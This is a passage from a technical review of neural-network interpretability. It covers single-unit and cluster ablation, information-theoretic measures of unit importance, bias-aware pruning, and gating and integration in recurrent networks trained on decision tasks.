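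Selectivity, however, is a poor measure of how much information a unit carries. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Unit A outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine, while unit B outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five. A has a higher selectivity than B (1 versus 0.38) but carries less information about the class (0.47 bits versus 1 bit). Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with mutual information. It was somewhat related to the effect of ablation in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but in general it was a poor predictor too.

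Both convolutional networks used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread. In CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it, batch normalisation made units less selective, raised their mutual information with the class, and made the networks more robust to ablation. Networks that had learned general rules were also more robust to ablation than networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. Removing a single unit from a good classifier is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

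### Damage to single classes

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, examined a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

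Such cases were common in the network's last convolutional layer. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, yet for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some damage, so the size of the drop alone proves little. Zhou and colleagues tested this by mathematically rotating the layer's activity and removing random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a single unit did, so the concentration in individual units is not just an effect of picking the worst class.

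Selectivity predicted this kind of damage better. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) replied in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that the correlation between selectivity and the worst single-class loss was significant but weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class will be damaged most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three networks to make this prediction from a unit's selectivity for each class, then tested it on two other networks. It was right for 38% of the units, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

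Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. Removing the ten "most informative" units for a class cut accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. But they had chosen these units by how much damage their removal did, so the result shows that a class depends on a small group of units, but not that an information measure would find that group.

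Experiments in 2026 avoid that circularity by choosing units based on their responses before removing them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified class-specific units in a general-purpose audio model. Disabling 26 units shared by the classical and jazz classes affected music classification, while disabling random units had no impact. In a test on emotional speech, disabling the units for anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed it only slightly on the others.

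*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) found a similar contrast in a language model. Its researchers scored each unit's impact on two sets of text, one from a target task and one random. Disabling the 28 units whose scores differed most between the two sets, about 0.006% of all units, reduced performance by 17.8%. Disabling 28 units with a high average impact, or 28 random ones, had almost no effect. This supports Zhou and colleagues on the main point, that a unit's response to a particular category helps predict how removing the unit will affect performance on that category.

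### One-bit information and cumulative ablation

Amjad, Liu and Geiger trained fully connected networks on three image datasets for *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), the most direct test of mutual information.

| Images | Units in each hidden layer | Networks per setting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 100, 100 | 50 |
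| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |

(All three sets have ten classes.)

For each set, they trained some networks with ReLU units and others with sigmoid units, which have the S-shaped output curve used in the worm model. They also varied the training method, using no extra technique, a penalty on large weights, dropout, or dropout with batch normalisation.

To estimate information, every unit's output was reduced to one bit. A sigmoid unit counted as on if its output exceeded 0.5, and a ReLU unit if its output exceeded 0. This makes the estimates very reliable, because two states and ten classes give only 20 joint states, and the 12,000 digit images set aside for estimation provide an average of 600 observations for each. It also means that a unit can carry at most 1 bit of information about the class, out of a possible 3.32. Finer bins gave almost the same ablation results,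 although in one sigmoid network a single bit was too coarse to show that selectivity increased from the first layer to the second.

Amjad and colleagues ranked the units by three quantities:

- Entropy, which shows how much a unit's state varies, whether or not the variation has anything to do with the class.
- Mutual information between the unit's state and the class.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity, which is the unit's highest specific information about any one class.

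The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of units. In the earlier example, unit A, which detects one class in ten, has a higher KL selectivity (3.32 bits) than unit B, which splits the classes in half (1 bit), but B has higher mutual information.

They then ablated the units cumulatively, setting the lowest-ranked unit to zero and measuring the error on new images, then setting the two lowest to zero, and so on. They repeated this from the top of the ranking and in random order. If a measure identifies the units that matter, removing the lowest-ranked units first should increase the error less than random removal does, and removing the highest-ranked first should increase it more.

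Cumulative ablation suits these networks because they have far more units than they need, so ablating one unit at a time would make almost every unit look unimportant. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Amjad and colleagues report that removing two units together often did more harm than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. They also found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

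### Why the relation reverses between layers

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a ReLU digit network together, mutual information appeared to be a misleading guide to which units mattered. Removing the least informative units first did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a weight penalty and large in those trained with dropout.

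When units were ranked within each layer separately, the relation between a unit's information and the damage from removing it was positive. In the first layer of the clothing networks, removing the least informative units did less damage than removing random units, and removing the most informative did more. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks showed the same general pattern, as did ReLU networks trained with other techniques, except batch normalisation.

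A relation that holds within each group but reverses when the groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox. These invented numbers show how it can arise in a network with three units in each of two layers:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the class (bits) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Accuracy lost if the unit is removed (points) | 6, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 3 |

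Within each layer, the correlation between information and damage is exactly 1. Across all six units it is −0.76, because the second layer has more information per unit but removing one of its units does less damage. If the losses add up, removing the three least informative units in the network causes a loss of 24 points. Removing three at random causes an average loss of 15 points, and removing the three most informative causes a loss of only 6.

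Real networks have both of the differences between layers that the example relies on. First-layer units detect general features, such as strokes, that individually carry little information about the class, but all later layers depend on them. Second-layer units combine these features into signals that are more specific to a class. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units carried less information than any second-layer unit, so ablating units across the whole network from least to most informative removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second.

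The second layer can also lose more units with little effect. Its only input is the first layer, so as a whole it cannot carry more information about the class than the first layer does. If each second-layer unit nevertheless carries more than a first-layer unit, the information in different second-layer units must overlap more. In the clothing networks, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 second-layer units had a negligible effect.

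The reversal does not fully account for Morcos and colleagues' findings, although Amjad and colleagues present it as the resolution. Morcos and colleagues also analysed their convolutional networks layer by layer and still found negative relations or none. Batch normalisation may explain the rest, since those networks used it and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in their own networks trained with it, even within a layer.

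The pattern across depth does not seem to be universal either. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019), which used a different measure of importance, reported that importance was strongly related to selectivity in shallow layers but less so in deeper ones, and that the relation was irregular in a network trained on ImageNet. Results for early layers may be mixed partly because class is the wrong target for them. Amjad and colleagues cite a study in which units selective for edge orientation were more important in shallow layers than unselective units. Tracing only class information would give the orientation-selective units low scores.

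### Where the relation stays weak within a layer

In the second layer of the digit networks, removing units by rank had nearly the same effect as removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the units there have high mutual information but the network can do without many of them. They believe the equally weak result in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks has the opposite cause. Units in that layer varied a lot but individually carried little information about the class, which suggests that the class information was synergistic.

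The deeper CIFAR-10 layers look more favourable to tracing. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 units were active and had positive scores. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Tracing predicted this correctly, but the prediction was easy because a ReLU unit that never switches on has zero entropy, and setting it to zero changes nothing. Amjad and colleagues note that inactive units strengthen the correlation. Ranking the active units is harder, and redundancy complicated it in the fourth layer. About 250 high-ranking units had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify, but 100 of them were enough for full performance.

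The measures also disagreed in one case, the second layer of the clothing networks. Removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity there did more harm than removing random units, while mutual information gave a sensible ranking. Units like B, which separate one half of the classes from the other, would produce this result, because ablation in order of selectivity removes them early even though they carry more information.

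In sigmoid networks, the relation was very weak in every layer. The results for networks with batch normalisation were inconclusive for both types of unit. These networks resisted random ablation better, and choosing which units to ablate by rank made little difference. Amjad and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation and dropout together increase redundancy in the deeper layers.

The replacement value probably explains less of the variation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero, contrary to the usual worry about zero ablation. This may be because zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit. Amjad and colleagues found that the difference did not hold in general, and that which replacement did more harm depended on the layer, the activation function and the training method.

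Later methods respond to redundancy and synergy by changing one side of the comparison or the other. On the ablation side, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. If $V(S)$ is the network's performance with only the units in set $S$ working, unit $i$ contributes

$$V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)$$

when it joins them. The Shapley value is this contribution averaged over every order in which the units could join. Suppose performance counts as 1 when the output is always right and 0 when it is a guess. The Shapley value is then ½ for each unit in both the copy case and the exclusive-or case. It therefore finds redundant units that single ablation misses, though it cannot tell them from synergistic ones. In a large network, the investigator has to estimate it from a sample of sets.

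Some information-based methods for shrinking networks use more than a unit's information about the class. *MI-PRUN* (2026) surveys earlier work, including one method that measures the dependency between filters in adjacent layers and another that chooses which units to keep so as to preserve the mutual information between layers. These methods come closer to measuring what the next layer can use, and they avoid the comparison between distant layers that made the whole-network ranking misleading.

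### Pruning by two kinds of information

A network often carries unwanted information along with the information its designers want. In their 2021 paper, Venkatesh and colleagues used this to test whether information flow can guide interventions. They traced both the correct label and a protected attribute, such as sex, which should not influence the answer, through each network. They had constructed counterexamples showing that flow can fail to predict an intervention's effect, and the experiments examined how well it predicts that effect in practice.

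The first networks had three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 of them on the same artificial data, each from different random starting weights. In these data the label and the protected attribute were independent, but two of the three input features depended strongly on the attribute. All three features helped to predict the label, so the networks learned to use these two as well.

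Venkatesh and colleagues then gradually reduced the weights of the units or connections with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. They measured bias by how well the network's output revealed the attribute. On average, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by only 2. When they chose which units or connections to weaken by the opposite ratio, bias rose and accuracy eventually fell, perhaps because the remaining, more biased units had more influence on the output.

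Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the test on 1994 US census data, using networks that predicted from age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex was the protected attribute. Pruning by the ratio again gave a better tradeoff between bias and accuracy than random pruning. But here the label was biased, because they had selected the records so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. Someone could therefore guess a person's sex correctly two times in three even from a perfectly accurate prediction. The artificial data had no such link, which is partly why pruning there could lower bias by 10 points while losing 2 points of accuracy.

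In a separate analysis, they removed one connection at a time and compared its weighted flow with the resulting loss of accuracy or bias.

| Network | Label flow and loss of accuracy | Attribute flow and loss of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer of 3 units | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer of 3 units | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers of 3 units | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
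| Digits, five hidden layers of 6 units | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

(Correlations, listed from the earliest connections analysed to the last. A positive value means that connections with more flow caused a larger loss.)

In the small networks, information flow helped predict the effect of cutting early connections but was a poor predictor for those in the final layer. Venkatesh and colleagues think the final layer is redundant because its two outputs encode a single yes/no answer, so cutting a connection to one output leaves the other intact.

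The digit network distinguished 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s with about 98% accuracy, with odd versus even as the protected attribute. The relation between flow and damage almost disappeared in this network. The highest correlation, 0.19, accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection from a larger network is unlikely to affect the output much. For this network, they also used a faster estimator that treats activity as normally distributed. It had worked on the census data but failed on the artificial data, where the relationships are nonlinear, so it may also have contributed to the weak correlations.

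In the digit network, flow was still useful for choosing what to prune when Venkatesh and colleagues pruned several units or connections together. The trade-off between bias and accuracy was similar to that in the small networks, but they had to prune more to get it. As with relay information in the digit classifiers described earlier, sets of units gave a clearer result than individual ones.

Some of the single-connection correlations may reflect weight more than information, because weighted flow includes the size of the connection's weight, which predicts importance by itself. Barrett and colleagues call the sum of a unit's absolute weights one of the best signals of its importance, and Zhou and colleagues found that it was related to both overall and single-class damage. Pruning whole units avoids this problem because it ranked units only by the ratio of the two flows. It did about as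 well as pruning connections on the artificial data, and better on the census data.

Future comparisons could separate the two influences by ranking units by weight alone. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which counts how many of the units with the largest weights are also among those whose removal reduces accuracy the most. Two unrelated lists of the top 100 out of 500 units would share about 20 by chance, so only a larger overlap would suggest that high-weight units tend to be the important ones.

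### The objection to ablating a trained network

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that single-unit ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on the unit. If performance falls, that shows the effect of removing the unit after training, but not that the network had to learn such a unit or benefited from having it. If performance stays the same, other units may be carrying the same information.

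Their alternative is to change what the network learns. They added a term to the training objective, so that the program minimised

$$\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{average selectivity}$$

When $\alpha$ is negative, training discourages class-selective units, and when it is positive, training encourages them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

Discouraging selectivity often left accuracy unchanged and sometimes improved it. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its original level. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy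 even at the weakest setting tested.

A network could satisfy the new objective by moving its selective signals from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, so training had suppressed selectivity in combinations as well as in single units.

These results are strong evidence that image classifiers do not need class-selective units, but they do not settle the role of mutual information. An unselective unit can carry a lot of information about the class, as unit B does, and batch normalisation lowered selectivity while raising mutual information. A comparable experiment on mutual information would have to penalise the information each unit carries about the class.

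The objection also matters less for localisation than for Leavitt and Morcos's own question, which is what a network needs in order to learn. A claim of localisation is about which units a particular trained network uses. Ablation addresses that directly if it covers sets of units as well as single ones, but retraining cannot because it produces a different network.

The effect of ablation also depends on when in training it is done. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in the early and intermediate layers rises sharply during the first few epochs and then subsides. Removing selective units does much more damage during that period than later. The paper describes the selective units that remain at the end of training as a vestige of the period when they were useful. Since Leavitt and Morcos's networks learned well with selectivity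 suppressed, that period is probably helpful but not essential. Even so, a trained network may contain units that carry clear information because of a role they had earlier in training.

Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), propose a further test for trained networks. If a network recognises round objects using units selective for curves, removing each of those units should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If the network relies more on a combination of units, removing the combined signal for curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with rotated directions is only a partial version of this test, because it used random combinations of units, not the combination that best represents a feature.

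## Integration and gating in recurrent networks trained on decision tasks

A recurrent network trained on a decision task is a closer match to the worm's steering circuit than an image classifier, which computes its answer in one pass and keeps no internal state between pictures that could open or close a gate. The recurrent network receives signals through separate inputs, combines them over time, and has to treat the same signal differently depending on context, much as the simulated worm's motor neurons pass a salt signal only during part of each head swing.

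### The context-dependent decision task

The standard task comes from an experiment in which monkeys watched coloured dots moving left or right, and a cue indicated whether to respond to the motion or the colour. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for a network of 100 units. Two inputs carry positive or negative evidence about motion and colour. Two context inputs, only one of which is on, specify which evidence is relevant. The sign of the network's single output is its choice.

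To see what tracing should find, suppose that motion and colour each favour left or right with equal probability, independently of each other and without noise. An idealised network would then contain these units:

| Unit | Motion information, motion context | Motion information, colour context | Colour information, motion context | Colour information, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
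| Gated motion unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Context unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All values in bits.)

The choice unit is an integration unit because it carries information from both inputs, though never from both on the same trial. Pooling the two contexts would show only 0.19 bits about each feature in this unit. The context unit supplies the gating signal. The choice unit's gating comes from the gated motion unit, the earliest unit with that pattern. Detecting the gating requires enough trials on which motion and colour conflict. If they always agreed, the choice unit would carry 1 bit about each in both contexts.

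In research on decisions, "integration" usually means something else: adding up noisy evidence over time. This has its own signature. If the evidence on a trial has variance $\sigma_s^2$ across trials and each time step adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, a unit that sums $n$ steps carries

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{n\,\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

bits about the evidence when both are normally distributed. With $\sigma_s^2/\sigma_n^2=0.1$, the information is 0.07 bits after one step, 0.5 after ten and 1.29 after fifty. The input unit stays at 0.07 bits at every step. A unit can accumulate evidence in this way from a single input, so a rising trace does not show that it combines motion with colour.

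### Synergy in networks that learn two tasks

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) measured synergy in recurrent networks with ten units. In the simplest tasks, two stimuli arrive through the same modality (a set of input channels), and the network reports which is stronger. In the contextual versions, stimuli arrive through both modalities, and the network has to ignore one modality.

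Each network learned two tasks. Congruent pairs of tasks relied on the same modality, and incongruent pairs on different ones. Some networks learned the tasks one after the other, while others practised both throughout training. For two units $X_1$ and $X_2$, Proca and colleagues calculated

$$\text{Syn}=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-\max\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

where the target $Y$ is the state of the whole hidden layer at the next time step. Synergy is thus what the pair provides beyond its more informative member. They divided it by the pair's total information and averaged over pairs, which included input units as well as hidden ones.

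Among networks that practised both tasks throughout, synergy was higher for incongruent task pairs than for congruent ones. Networks that learned incongruent tasks one after the other partly forgot the first task and had lower accuracy and synergy. For congruent tasks, training order had little effect on either. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the flexible use of several modalities.

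This conclusion is less certain because the measure can report synergy between units that do not interact. If one unit holds a motion bit, another holds an independent colour bit and the next state copies both, the formula gives 1 bit of synergy, half the total, and no unique information. Yet Proca and colleagues describe separate groups of units for separate tasks as a strategy that relies on unique information. They used Williams and Beer's definition as a check, but it has the same problem. Higher synergy after incongruent training may therefore mean only that different units hold different information.

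The estimator that Proca and colleagues used for the recurrent networks also limits the conclusion. It reshapes each variable into a normal distribution and then relies on correlations, so it would assign 0 bits to an exclusive-or pair, the clearest case of synergy.

Their removal experiments instead used small feedforward networks, with two layers of ten units, that learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute the exclusive-or of both. They ranked the units in each layer by average synergy with the rest of the layer, then set them to zero one after another from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Removing the most synergistic units did more damage, especially in the exclusive-or networks.

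Dropout during training increased redundancy in both kinds of network and made them more tolerant of losing units later. Copy networks trained with dropout could lose more than half their units without performing worse. Exclusive-or networks trained with dropout could lose more of their least synergistic units than those trained without it, but still failed quickly when they lost the most synergistic ones.

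This is good evidence that the synergy ranking predicts damage in these small networks, but the reason is unclear. Proca and colleagues suggest that synergistic units may carry more information in total, may be needed for integration, or may be more fragile, since losing one unit destroys the information it provided jointly with others. Inactive units may also explain part of the result, as in Amjad and colleagues' classifiers.

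In another experiment, agents learned by trial and error to choose a direction in a simulated 3D arena based on the objects around them. Synergy rose when the rule changed from a two-bit to a three-bit exclusive-or, even though the agents did not fully master the harder rule. It did not rise when only the travel distance increased, so more difficult training alone does not explain the rise.

### Removing clusters of units

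Other researchers identified the units that serve a function without using information theory, then removed those units. Their usual measure is task variance, the variance of a unit's activity across the stimuli of one task. It is closely related to state-conditional information, and the two measures rank units in the same order when activity is normally distributed with equal noise. But task variance does not show which stimulus feature made the unit's activity vary.

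In an early application, researchers trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks at once and grouped the units by their task variances. One network contained a clear example of integration and gating. One group of units was active mainly when the first modality was relevant, another mainly when the second was, and a third in both contexts. Removing the first group stopped the network from performing the contextual task for the first modality but did not impair the other decision tasks. Removing the third group impaired all the decision tasks.

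The weights showed that the two specialised groups inhibited each other and that both excited the shared group. The context input for the second modality had strong negative weights to the first group, which explains why that group fell silent in the second context. The context inputs therefore gated the specialised groups, while the shared group acted as an integrator. This is the closest known counterpart to the worm circuit in the cluster studies, although the researchers identified the gating signals from the weights instead of from an information measure.

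Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated why removing such clusters harms some tasks and spares others. They trained networks on 15 tasks and calculated task variance separately for each period of a trial, such as stimulus, memory and response. They also looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the input is constant. For example, a ring of fixed points can store the direction of a stimulus after the stimulus disappears. They call the dynamics around such a set of points a dynamical motif, and found that tasks with similar requirements often used the same motif.

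Removing a cluster affected the motifs associated with it. In one network, the activity of one cluster varied mostly during delayed responses, and removing it impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points for the response period changed markedly, while those for the stimulus period barely moved. Removing a cluster tied to one modality likewise affected the tasks that used that modality. These results support the view that functions are localised to groups of units, where a function is a step shared by several tasks rather than a whole task.

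The delayed response also involves a kind of gate that single-unit tracing can miss. During the delay, the network's ring of fixed points lies in directions that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into directions that do. Suppose the output is the sum of two units and the remembered value is $m$. During the delay the units hold $m$ and $-m$, so the output is 0. During the response both hold $m$, so the output is $2m$. The value of either unit is enough to determine $m$ in both periods, but the output carries information about $m$ only during the response.

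*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* removed each cluster in turn to test whether it was necessary, and left each one as the only active cluster to test whether it was sufficient. A cluster's role in the same task could differ considerably between modalities. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* silenced clusters and separately reported the share of trials the network completed and its accuracy on those trials. This distinguishes a network that chooses badly from one that no longer responds.

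Recurrent networks can develop specialised groups of units under different training methods. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) found functionally distinct populations in a network that learned a context-dependent task from rewards alone. These populations excited themselves and inhibited each other. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) encouraged specialisation directly by training recurrent networks to minimise the mutual information between subgroups of units.

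### Functions that lie along directions

Whether clusters of single units appear depends heavily on the activation function. The 20-task study compared 256 networks with different designs. More than 80% of those with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive) formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh (an S-shaped function with outputs from −1 to 1) or a version of tanh cut off below zero formed only two clusters, the fewest the method allowed.

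Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in the tanh networks, but these were not aligned with individual units. They attribute the difference to pressure on the network to keep potentially conflicting computations in perpendicular directions of its activity. Two patterns are perpendicular when the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. If no entry can be negative, every product must be zero, so the two patterns cannot share an active unit. If entries can be negative, two patterns can share active units and still be perpendicular, as with $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

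A small example shows what this does to tracing and ablation. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent signals, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let two units hold

$$x=A+B,\qquad y=A-B.$$

The network reads $A$ from $x+y$ and $B$ from $x-y$. Each unit carries 0.5 bits about $A$ and 0.5 bits about $B$. Setting either unit to zero lowers accuracy on both signals from 100% to 75%, so both tracing and ablation show that neither unit is specialised. But the sum $x+y$ carries 1 bit about $A$ and none about $B$. Removing that direction lowers accuracy on $A$ to chance and does not affect accuracy on $B$.

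Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, made this comparison in networks trained on 11 tasks. They focused on two tasks that share no requirements: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. For each task, they looked for a part of the network's activity that was sufficient for it, set that part to zero at every time step, and tested the network on both tasks. Their index is high when removing each task's part impairs that task but not the other.

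| What they removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a search for a better division of the units reached only 0.08, so a poor choice of units does not explain the score of zero. The function could be localised only by using directions across the population. Saha and colleagues tested these directions by ablation on new trials, which gives stronger evidence than a decoder's accuracy would. But the two tasks were unrelated, and separating two contexts of the same task could be harder.

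Training history also affects whether units specialise. When networks in the 20-task study learned their tasks one after another, with a technique that protected earlier learning, most units took part in both contextual tasks. Recordings from monkeys showed a similar pattern. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* also reports many units with mixed responses in a trained network, where sensory integration took place across two perpendicular but intersecting subspaces (sets of directions).

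### Inferring a small circuit inside a large network

If function lies along directions, an investigator needs a way to find the ones the network uses. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, model the activity $y$ of a large network as a projection of a much smaller circuit with activity $x$:

$$y=Qx,\qquad \dot x=-x+f(w_{\text{rec}}x+w_{\text{in}}u)$$

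Here $u$ is the input, $f$ is the ReLU function, $w_{\text{rec}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are the small circuit's weights, and each column of $Q$ is the pattern across the large network that corresponds to one node of the small circuit. A program adjusts the weights and $Q$ until the small circuit reproduces the large network's activity and performs the task.

Applied to a network of 50 ReLU units trained on the motion and colour task, the method produced a small circuit with eight nodes: two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on new trials. Its connections form a simple gate, in which the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes and the colour-context node inhibits the motion nodes. The cue disappears before the stimulus arrives, so the network has to maintain the gating signal itself, whereas the simulated worm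 receives it from outside.

A good fit does not prove that the network works this way, particularly since Langdon and Engel chose what the eight nodes should represent. They therefore tested the inferred connections against the large network's weights, which the fitting procedure never used. They projected these weights onto the columns of $Q$, and the result correlated at 0.89 with the inferred circuit.

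They then altered the small circuit's connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^{T}$ to the large network's weight matrix, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the corresponding columns of $Q$. This spreads a single change in the small circuit over many connections in the large one. As the small circuit predicted, weakening the inhibition from motion context to colour made the large network's choices depend on colour when only motion should have counted, and weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice reduced right-hand choices in the colour context.

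The same kind of gate appeared in all 200 networks trained from different random starting weights. Their inferred circuits fell into three groups, two of which represented the stimuli asymmetrically, but all three suppressed the irrelevant feature. As with the evolved worm circuits, different weights produced a similar flow of signals. A fixed wiring diagram is less likely to explain the similarity here, because training could set the recurrent connections, as long as each unit either excited or inhibited all its targets.

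Earlier analyses of such networks and of monkeys' prefrontal cortex had found little suppression of the irrelevant feature. Langdon and Engel reproduced this result in their own network. A linear decoder trained to read motion strength worked equally well whether motion was relevant or not, so by this measure the network did not gate motion. But when they stimulated the network along the decoder's direction, its choices hardly changed. Equally strong stimulation along the motion direction from the inferred circuit shifted its choices as predicted.

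Changing activity along a direction that decodes a signal well can have no effect on behaviour. Suppose one unit carries the motion signal plus a random fluctuation and another carries only the fluctuation. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, which recovers the motion signal exactly. But if the next unit adds the two, moving activity along the decoder's direction has no effect on it, because the first unit rises by as much as the second falls.

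Finding stimulus information in the population therefore does not rule out a gate. To trace the information, one has to check whether it lies in the directions that later units use. Langdon and Engel could not run this kind of intervention in the monkeys, but the irrelevant feature was less suppressed on trials where the monkey made an error, as expected if a gate had failed.

### Networks with built-in gates

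Some recurrent networks contain gates by design, so an investigator knows where the gating signals are before tracing begins. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new state is a mixture of the old state and a proposed new value $\tilde h_t$:

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

The gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes it from the current input and the previous state. An LSTM separates the stored memory $c_t$ from the output $h_t$ and has three gates:

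$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new information enters, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. If the output gate closes while the forget gate stays open, stimulus information disappears from the output until the output gate reopens, but it remains in the memory $c_t$. An investigator therefore has to count $c_t$ as a unit too, rather than recording only the outputs.

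We can calculate what an information measure should recover for a GRU. Suppose the old state is 0 and the proposed value is a normally distributed stimulus with variance 1. The gate is 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other, and noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added before the next unit.

| Gate | Information in the first context | Information in the second context |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.04 bits | 0.03 bits |
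| Fixed at its mean of 0.5 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

This gating signal carries no stimulus information, like the one in the earlier worked example. Mean ablation reveals its role by removing the difference between contexts, whereas zero ablation removes the whole signal and cannot distinguish a gate from an ordinary relay.

In a trained network, each gate depends on the input and the previous state, so it can carry stimulus information and store some of the memory as well as control the flow of information. A gate may also stay at a nearly constant value and do no gating in a particular task. Investigators therefore have to check how each gate behaves before treating it as a known gate when testing a tracing method. Hintze and colleagues compared how much the information about different features overlapped within units of evolved LSTMs, but this does not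 test whether a measure can recover the gates.

*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* uses a separate neuromodulatory signal that can reconfigure the network's dynamics for different tasks. In its test tasks, the network responds to an immediate or remembered stimulus in the same or the opposite direction. Because the control signal is separate from the main network, this design would be a cleaner test case than a GRU, whose states serve as both content and control.

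Built-in gates do not seem to determine whether functions become localized in single units. In the comparison of 256 networks, using GRUs instead of ordinary recurrent units affected the number of clusters much less than the choice of activation function did.

### Informational and dynamical explanations of one agent

Driscoll and colleagues explain a network by its fixed points and the paths its activity takes around them, while the worm study traces where information goes. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical ways to examine the same system, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which is right.

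In 2015, Beer and Williams used both informational and dynamical analysis to study a single evolved agent. The agent had to compare the sizes of two objects encountered one after the other, so it had to store the first size and combine it with the second. The informational analysis followed information about the sizes through the agent until it contributed to a decision. The dynamical analysis described how the agent's state moved over time and how the geometry of those movements produced one decision or the other.

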